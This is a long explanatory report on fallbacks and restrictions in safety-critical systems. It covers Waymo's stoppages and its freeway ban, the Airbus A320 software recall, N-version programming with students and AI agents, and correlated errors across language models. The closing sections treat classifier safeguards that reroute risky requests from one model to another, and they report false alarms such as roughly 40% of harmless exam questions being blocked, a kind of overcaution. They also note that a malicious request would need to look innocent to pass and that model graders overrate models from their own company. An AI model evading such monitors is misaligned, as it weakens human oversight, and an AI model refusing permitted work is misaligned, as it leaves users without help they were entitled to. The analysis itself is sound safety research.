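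His distinction between software and management is less clear than it sounds, though, because the software determined when a car needed to send a request and where it waited for the answer. A car that waits in a parking space barely affects other people, even if the wait is 18 minutes. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for the stop. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as Level 4, the industry's label for a car that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

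### Did the phone network fail as well?

The blackout caused many cars to request help at once. If it also cut the connection that carried those requests, the same event would have both increased the need for the fallback and blocked access to it.

Within days of the outage, Axios reported that it had knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and that several self-driving experts suspected a loss of signal had cut the cars off from remote staff. Smith, also writing within days, raised the same idea but called it speculation and said he hadn't asked Waymo whether its cars could switch between networks. Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests, both then and at the hearing in March 2026, and did not mention a network failure.

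A backlog can form only if requests get through, so the link can't have been down for every car, though it could have been down for some or slow for many. If a weak signal had slowed the staff from 50 answers a minute to 40, a new request 20 minutes into the surge would have waited 20 minutes instead of 12. Bystanders couldn't tell a car waiting for an answer from a car with no signal. The surge in requests is well established, but the network's part in the stoppage remains uncertain. Waymo's records of when each request left a car and when it arrived could settle the question.

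An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could cut power and phone service over a much larger area, and debris would make the cars request help more often. Koopman warned of thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. More operators wouldn't help a car that couldn't reach them, so it would need to be able to leave the traffic lane by itself.

### Fewer questions or fewer cars

Waymo could have hired enough staff for the worst day. In the invented example, that means a team able to answer 80 requests a minute, and three-quarters of the team would be idle on a normal day. The company told the city in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

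Waymo's main remedy was a fleet-wide update that tells the cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively" and send fewer requests for human checks. In the example, a 40% cut would bring the 80 requests a minute down to 48, and no backlog would form. However, this removes a human check at the junctions where the cars' software was least confident. Every car also relies on the same outage information, so if it is wrong or late, it will affect all of them at once.

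Some human confirmation checks are better to cut than others. Waiting for confirmation after a collision causes few problems, because collisions are rare and one car's crash doesn't usually make another's more likely. A blackout, however, can darken hundreds of traffic signals at once. A company can require a human answer for events that affect one car at a time, but it needs a fallback that works without a human answer for events that affect the whole fleet. Few events belong wholly to one kind, and an earthquake could cause many collisions at once.

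The next large stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery and needed towing. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also describes a car that drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The cars couldn't have driven out of a jam that had trapped human drivers too. But crowds leaving a display are predictable, and an operator can decide to keep its fleet away from the bridge that evening, just as a human driver with a low battery can.

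Waymo did something like this before the storm of 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, the company tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service around 11 a.m. Like its restriction on freeway driving the same month, the smaller fleet was a way to limit the risk without taking every car off the road. In the example, keeping half the cars at the depot cuts the requests from 80 a minute to 40, which the staff can handle.

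The register lists two cars in trouble that day, the one that blocked Oak Street and another that broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. That is a better result than in December, though the two days are hard to compare because the storm didn't put out the traffic lights across a third of the city, as the December blackout did. Help also seems to have still been scarce, since the passenger couldn't reach Waymo's support line that day.

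### Who clears the road, and what the law requires

During the blackout, Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars by the company's count, and emergency crews moved two. SFCTA puts the total at 63 or more. Officials complained that firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed that they shouldn't have to do this work. Smith calls this work a subsidy from the city to the companies. Emergency crews have also had problems outside San Francisco. The day before the March hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

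Crash statistics don't capture the harm that stopped cars cause by blocking others. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't count harm to a patient in an ambulance held up by a stopped car. Public records of robotaxi stops also describe problems for passengers and pedestrians who need accessible routes. They also show that current designs have no dependable way to recognise who is in charge at an emergency scene and follow that person's spoken instructions or gestures.

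A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required robotaxi operators to staff a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, about a hundredth of the time the dispatcher had waited in December. The law also provides for emergency geofences, boundaries around a fire or accident scene that robotaxis must respect. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, but Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to doing so.

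The 30-second limit applies to the phone line for emergency crews, not to requests from the cars. An operator could meet it by moving staff from the cars' requests to the phones, which would get help to a blocked fire engine sooner but leave more cars stopped in the road.

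## Waymo's freeway restriction of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads. Waymo had already tried three times to stop its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes. Three years earlier, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. The freeway order is the clearest case so far of a regulator restricting a driverless service rather than withdrawing it.

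### Twenty-four cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and the first known cases of its cars entering freeway roadworks came five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars notice and respond to closures.

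On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a safety recall on 8 June. Between 16 and 29 June it installed new software on all the affected cars. The update improved their recognition of work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. According to NHTSA's document, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. The dates may differ because the cars returned to freeways before they carried passengers there.

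The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to get past. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes it driving briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

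| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Freeway restriction, then measures to notice closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restriction, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Freeway pause in every market, after the California order |

The last two rows come from Waymo's federal filing for the November recall, as Rivers reports it. The dates suggest that the Burlingame cars are among the eight. If so, the three cars of 9 November are a separate group, and they drove into lanes marked with cones three days after an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Waymo's filing, quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

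Press reports also differ on the number of vehicles. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system and capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where an officer directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 cars, including cars with the sixth-generation system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the June figure of 3,871 for the November recalls.

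At least 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days, as one would expect from a common-cause failure. Waymo could limit further entries by closing a stretch of road to its whole fleet within minutes of the first one. But someone would have to notice that first entry, because a car that hasn't recognised the closure won't report it.

### What the order forbids and how Waymo can lift it

The order restricts two of Waymo's permits, one for its commercial service and one for driverless testing. Together, the restrictions stop the company from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a DMV spokesman quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars can still use surface streets, where Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week, but some riders will have longer trips.

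Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the DMV had no power to require. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin alongside the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

California had recently added such partial measures to its rules. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that from 1 July 2026, repeated or severe violations could lead to "incremental enforcement actions", the most severe being suspension or revocation. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may wait too long to act, because a shutdown also ends hundreds of thousands of trips that were going well.

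To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV hasn't set a timetable. In June, Waymo judged for itself when its repair was good enough. Now the restriction stays in force in California until the DMV is satisfied, although Waymo can still decide alone when to return to freeways in the other states.

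The evidence may take months to collect. Eight cars entered closed lanes in the 37 days to 6 November. Suppose that supervised test cars drive a tenth as many freeway miles as the driverless fleet did. Even if the software hadn't improved, they would be expected to enter a closed lane only 0.8 times in 37 days, with a 45% chance of no entries. A month without an entry would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. It would take about four and a half months for the chance of seeing no entries with unimproved software to fall to 5%, and longer because entries come in clusters. Waymo could speed this up by sending supervised cars to known roadworks, provided that their maps don't already mark the closures.

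### Why road class makes a good boundary

Unlike a freeway ban, a rule against entering closed lanes would allow nearly all freeway trips. But a car can obey that rule only if it recognises that a lane is closed, which Waymo's cars had failed to do. The November filing describes the flaw as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

Waymo can enforce a freeway ban without relying on the car's perception, because its maps already distinguish freeways from other roads and the route planner can exclude them before the car sets off. Outsiders can also check compliance, because any highway patrol officer can see when a car on a freeway has an empty driver's seat.

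| Boundary | What the company or car must know | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways | Which roads are freeways | Gives up many safe trips |
| No freeways at night | The same, and the time | Leaves daytime closures |
| No stretches with planned roadworks | Where and when crews will close lanes | Misses unlisted or early closures |
| No closed lanes | Whether a lane is closed | Fails with the original flaw |

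The third boundary is the most tempting compromise, and Waymo had tried something like it. The Phoenix work zones were planned in advance, and the measures that accompanied the June software were supposed to identify such zones better. This approach depends on road crews publishing accurate plans and following them, rather than on the car's sensors. If a crew starts an hour early or closes one more lane than planned, the list is wrong for every car at once.

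A night-time ban would be as easy to enforce as a full one. Road crews often work at night, so it might remove much of the danger and still allow commuters to use the freeway. Neither the June filing nor its July amendment gives the times of day of the 24 entries, so it is unclear whether a night-time ban would have prevented most of them.

The weather limits Waymo set after the San Antonio flood were a weaker boundary than the freeway ban, because Waymo can't predict from a forecast which drain will back up.

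Restricting where a car drives does not work for hazards whose locations cannot be predicted. The other recall of 19 November followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily hid the officer from it. CarScoops, which published Rivers's article, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car apparently treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the officer's orders. Waymo could not map in advance where police would direct traffic, so it had to repair the flaw. It finished installing the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

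The freeway ban also spares Waymo from choosing a fallback for a car that discovers it is in a closed lane, where no minimal risk condition is obviously good. Stopping could leave the car in the path of construction lorries, while squeezing back out between the cones would mean joining fast traffic at low speed. The June software at least made the car slow down on suspicion alone, and Waymo expanded what its remote assistance could do for a car in a work zone. Both measures help only if the car eventually notices the cones or someone in the office happens to be watching.

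### The risk left on surface streets

Keeping cars off freeways makes the consequences of the software flaw less severe, because a car at 65 mph carries nearly five times as much energy as the same car at 30. The flaw remains, though, and cities have roadworks too, so a car that misreads cones at 65 mph may misread them at 30. The restriction also protects less well against wide 50 mph roads with traffic lights, which aren't freeways but have some of the same dangers. Road class only approximates how dangerous a road is, but a boundary based on it is easy to enforce.

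Other known problems had occurred on surface streets. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted six Waymo recalls by June, for faults that included driving into flooded roads and hitting chains, gates and utility poles at low speed. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

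The ban could increase the risk by moving trips onto streets with pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile because they have none of these. Some riders will also switch from the slower robotaxi to a car with a human driver.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on freeways and three on streets, and that robotaxis have 80% fewer on both, leaving aside closed lanes. A ten-mile trip then has these risks:

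| Ten-mile trip | Injury crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi on the freeway | 2 |
| Robotaxi on surface streets | 6 |
| Human driver on the freeway | 10 |

Each million trips that move from the freeway to the streets would add four injury crashes, and each million that move to human drivers would add eight. If the ban affects 50,000 trips a week and all of them move to the streets, it adds about ten injury crashes a year. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eleven times in the 40 days to 9 November, which is about 100 times a year at that rate. On these numbers, the ban would reduce injury crashes only if more than one in ten of those entries would have led to an injury crash.

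Waymo has the data to replace the invented numbers with real ones. The comparison also treats all injuries alike, although a car driving into a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. And it leaves out that road workers, unlike passengers, have no choice about being exposed to the risk from a robotaxi.

### No collisions, but an imminent hazard

Waymo told the DMV that the incidents on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the 13 entries behind the June recall had caused no injuries or collisions either, and Waymo says it knows of none from the closed lanes in the November recall.

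Waymo's 24 entries without a collision make a very high collision rate unlikely, but they don't show that the risk is small. If one entry in 50 led to a collision, there would still be a 62% chance of getting through 24 without one. At one in ten, the break-even rate in the example above, the chance would be 8%. Cars that enter the same closure on the same day face much the same conditions, so their entries aren't fully independent. If the 24 entries amount to only ten independent ones, the chance at one in ten rises to 35%.

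The company also points to its wider crash record. According to Potter, it claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries in driverless operation. These figures are a good argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but they are much less informative about freeway roadworks. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only a year, with two interruptions, so most of the miles behind the averages probably came from surface streets. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of even the freeway miles, so a car could drive into every one it met and still have an excellent average.

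The DMV based its finding of "imminent hazard" on the narrower point that the cars kept entering zones where people and machines were at work. Its spokesman stressed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. That timing is the strongest part of the case for the order. After April, a regulator could reasonably have let Waymo try a repair. By November, three attempts had fallen short, the last within days, and Waymo had no fourth ready. The filing for closed freeway lanes still lists the remedy as under development, with the freeway ban as the interim measure.

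Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to reconcile with the clusters in its own filings, such as seven cars entering closed lanes on one day.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked, even after a year. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a record of the December 2025 recall, lists 3,067 cars with software released before 5 November 2025. Waymo had updated them all before it filed the recall.

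In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. It covers nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

This is bad news for Waymo, but it doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because the period since the update is long and the fleet has grown. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 cars passed stopped buses a total of ten times in the ten school weeks before the update, and a fleet of 3,500 did so 30 times in the 36 school weeks after it. Three-quarters of the violations would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate per car would have fallen by about half. That reduction would hardly satisfy parents or a regulator that had accepted the update as the remedy for the defect.

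The later violations may also have a different cause. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too early. In an information request to Waymo, NHTSA defined violations more broadly to include passing a bus that was only preparing to let children on or off, and passing one at any time while its stop arm was out. An update could fix the early starts but not the failures to stop at all.

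The recall filing hints at why the flaw might be hard to fix. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up what NHTSA's published copy calls "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A car that moves off to get out of a bus's way may be following that rule when moving is most dangerous. Similarly, in the June freeway recall, some cars had put avoiding other hazards ahead of avoiding the work zone. Better cameras wouldn't correct a wrong priority, and changing the priority could cause other problems, such as cars hesitating behind every parked bus.

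Waymo can't easily use a restriction to keep its cars away from school buses. The buses stop on ordinary residential streets, so a boundary that reliably avoided them would close much of a city to robotaxis every school morning and afternoon. A narrower restriction could follow each school district's bus routes and timetables, but it would fail when a bus ran late. Waymo could stop using freeways while it worked on a remedy because most of its service runs elsewhere, but it has to fix its handling of school buses while its cars are still driving past children. To establish whether the fix worked, NHTSA will need the number of violations per mile before and after the update.

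## The Airbus A320 software recall of 2025: one flaw in every copy

Waymo had to write new software to keep its cars out of closed lanes, and its first attempts fell short. In November 2025 Airbus had a faster remedy for a dangerous flaw in thousands of A320-family airliners, because it could return to the previous version of the software, which didn't have the flaw. People called this a recall, but legally it was an airworthiness directive, which bars an affected aircraft from normal service until its operator has done the required work.

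### The upset on JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four to five seconds. According to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes US accident records, the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

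An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, including the elevators that raise and lower the nose. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue blamed ELAC 2 and replaced it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the upset likely happened during an ELAC switchover, when control passes from one computer to the other. The nose may therefore have dropped as a fallback was taking over.

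On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), which went to airlines the same day, identified only one model of computer as affected, the ELAC B running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overload the airframe.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) gave airlines until the end of 29 November to fix affected aircraft. After that, an unfixed aircraft could fly only to reach a workshop, in at most three flights without passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a matching order and confirmed it in January (FAA, 2026).

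The orders withdrew only the aircraft with the faulty software. Other A320s kept flying, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Mechanics could identify an affected computer by its part number, so this restriction was at least as easy to enforce as Waymo's freeway ban. Restricting flights only during solar storms would have let more aircraft keep flying, but it would have depended on space-weather forecasts and on the sun being the real cause.

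### What later investigation changed

The sun's role soon became doubtful. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that the JetBlue aircraft had been exposed to only normal radiation for its altitude, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system may have caused the upset instead. If so, a ban on flying during solar storms wouldn't have prevented it, because cosmic rays arrive all the time.

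The software's role is also still unconfirmed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, released in January 2026 while the investigation was still open, lists a concern with the ELAC software's design only as a possible contributing factor. In July EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which uses the same cautious wording about the computer. EASA kept the requirement to remove L104 from the affected aircraft, allowed airlines to install later versions without the flaw, and clarified which changes they must make to their flight manuals.

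### What a second copy protects against

A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, cites an estimate of about 60 such errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a strong solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a flight computer with one megabyte of exposed memory (an invented figure) would have one flip about every 17 hours. Two such computers would both have one in the same second about once in a million hours. A second computer is therefore good protection, as long as something detects that the first has gone wrong.

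Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Several computers do the same calculation, and a vote rejects the odd result. Software can add further protection. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted one. He suspects that L104 added a function with too little software protection and no cross-check by the other computers. He presents this as a guess, since Airbus hadn't released further details.

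Duplicate computers don't protect against a plain design mistake, because both computers produce the same error at the same moment and comparing them shows no disagreement. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, notes that parts that wear out tend to fail independently, but that this cannot be assumed of programs. Physical parts can also fail from a shared cause, as when the three airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 iced up.

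A stray particle strikes at random and would normally disturb only one computer, so the duplicate computer probably helped on flight 1230. But all of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft had the same weakness, so Airbus had to deal with them all in one weekend.

Airbus also protects its aircraft with computers of different designs. *Software Engineering Case Studies* (Sommerville, 2004) describes primary and secondary flight control computers from different companies, with different processors. This can keep an aircraft controllable if both computers of one type fail, but it doesn't prevent one computer from commanding a violent movement before the fault is detected.

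### Why rollback worked

Airlines returned most of the affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. On some aircraft, mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers. On others, they had to replace both computers with units that already contained it, so an airline without spares had to wait. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. The same day, ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reported that Colombia's Avianca had halted bookings for travel until 8 December and that JetBlue was cancelling 20 flights.

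This speed depended on Airbus having kept an old version that worked with the rest of the aircraft. The old version also had to be free of the flaw, and Airbus stated that all earlier ELAC B software was. Otherwise Airbus would have had no safe version to go back to, like the company whose delivery robots had never recognised floods. Besides loading the old software, airlines had to amend their flight manuals to match it.

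Airbus's alert describes L104 as supporting "safety beyond standard", so airlines probably lost a safety improvement when they went back to the old version to remove the flaw. Avoiding the risk of structural failure was worth that loss, but the loss is a reason not to stay on the old version forever.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming is meant to guard against a shared design mistake by having separate teams write different programs for the same task and letting the programs vote. Its benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

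Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program that passed 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

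About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which means the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the first ones examined all involved students from both. Experience didn't prevent them either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

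### The criticisms and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of a disciplined development process. In their view, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a six-page specification left too little room for diversity. UCLA's own experiment used a 64-page specification and, according to the critics, found few identical faults. One of them, Mark Joseph, called for evidence from real systems and gave the Airbus A320 as an example.

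In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The longer specification partly dictated how to write the program, which reduces diversity. Their strongest point was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs tested this and also rejected independence.

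The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics reasonably argued that the method can still be useful, and Knight and Leveson's own figures support them. A single program failed on about 700 of every million inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore made failures about 18 times rarer, which is valuable. But a designer who assumed independence would have calculated from the programs' individual failure rates that the vote would fail only about once per million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times.

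Joseph also objected to counting a vote as failed when most of the programs were wrong in different ways, because then the system at least doesn't act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. They are right when the system has no fallback, but the Airbus A310 had one. Two different programs controlled its wing slats and flaps. If the programs kept disagreeing, the slats and flaps were disconnected, which was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for landing without them.

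### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of their 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Both experiments used a million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
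|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting cut the AI programs' average failures to a third, but most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Excluding that program, the average program failed about 173 times, not much more than the average for a vote among three programs.

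The reason is that many of the programs made the same mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they tested the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than necessary. Two programs with this mistake can outvote a third that is correct.

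Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each had at least one failure, 65% of same-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. These figures come from a single specification with one program per configuration, so they can't show how often agents share failures on other tasks.

### How often AI models agree on a wrong answer

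*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing the models' agreement with random choice overstates how much they have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. But a designer who wants models to check each other has the same problem whether the agreement comes from the models or from the questions.

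Models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. A designer who picks the two best models from rival companies may therefore get less diversity than expected. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

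Such agreement makes a model less effective at checking another model's answers. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, and the checker would also get 40 of them wrong. If they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, the checker would approve 24 of the errors, compared with about 13 if it chose among wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

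A follow-up, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), tried to predict shared failures from differences in how models seem to produce their answers. The link was modest, partly because models from 20 providers differed so little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that mixing models makes joint failures rarer, but improves reliability less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

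### What a different design is worth

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a software researcher's blog, puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times the cost of one, but notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Someone still has to test, run and update every version.

The money may be better spent on more testing. In the 2026 experiment, a program that failed on 419 of the million inputs, as the worst votes of three did, had a 92% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests but would have had only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. More testing could have removed most of the programs with the shared mistake without any voting, if the testers had a correct reference program. Without one, they could only compare the versions with each other, and versions with the same mistake would give the same wrong answers.

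Designers also can't judge diversity by looking at the code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures separately how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. Only the second measurement can be used to estimate β, the shared portion of failures in the beta-factor model. The result doesn't stay valid for long, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. The A320 recall supports this recommendation, since a single update gave thousands of aircraft a weakness that the previous version didn't have.

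## AI models and agents: rerouting, rolling back and withdrawing

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change what every customer gets within hours, whereas airlines needed a weekend to put old software back into their A320s. The company can send risky requests to another model, return to an earlier version, or switch the model off. All three have happened with general-purpose models since 2025, and the disruption to users has varied widely.

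### Rerouting: Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software weaknesses so well that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they detect one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

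The layout resembles Simplex, with the classifiers as the runtime monitor and Opus as the backup controller. But nobody has proved Opus safe the way engineers prove a backup controller safe. Opus is safer only because it gives a malicious user less help. Rerouting therefore protects against misuse of Fable's abilities but not against ordinary wrong answers, which Opus probably gives more often.

Anthropic has since added a few tasks in developing advanced language models to the triggers and now sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that the user didn't write can cause a switch. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and changing back may cause another switch because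 the original text is still in the conversation.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. For developers who connect their own software to the model, switching is off by default. Unless they set it up, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code, with a note of why the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake this for a normal answer.

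Customers pay for some of the classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, but it does charge for blocked biology requests, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay for both the refusal and Opus's answer.

### False alarms and misses

*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of AI agents, gives some idea of what users lose when safeguards divert tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. Fable's combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Fable never answered those tasks, so how much better it would have done on them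 is unknown.

The loss is larger when no other model answers the refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% once refusals counted as failures. If the higher figure covers only the questions it answered, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the set. Exam questions are harmless, so that share is a rough false alarm rate for one kind of scientific question.

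Anthropic's launch figure is much lower, with the safeguards triggering in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes every session in which the model switches, whether or not the switch was a mistake. Few users are likely to be malicious, so most switches are probably false alarms, as with the detectors for rare driving hazards.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. This is the same trade-off as in a Simplex monitor that switches early. Anthropic has both narrowed and widened this safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. For the later Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity but allowed the model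 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

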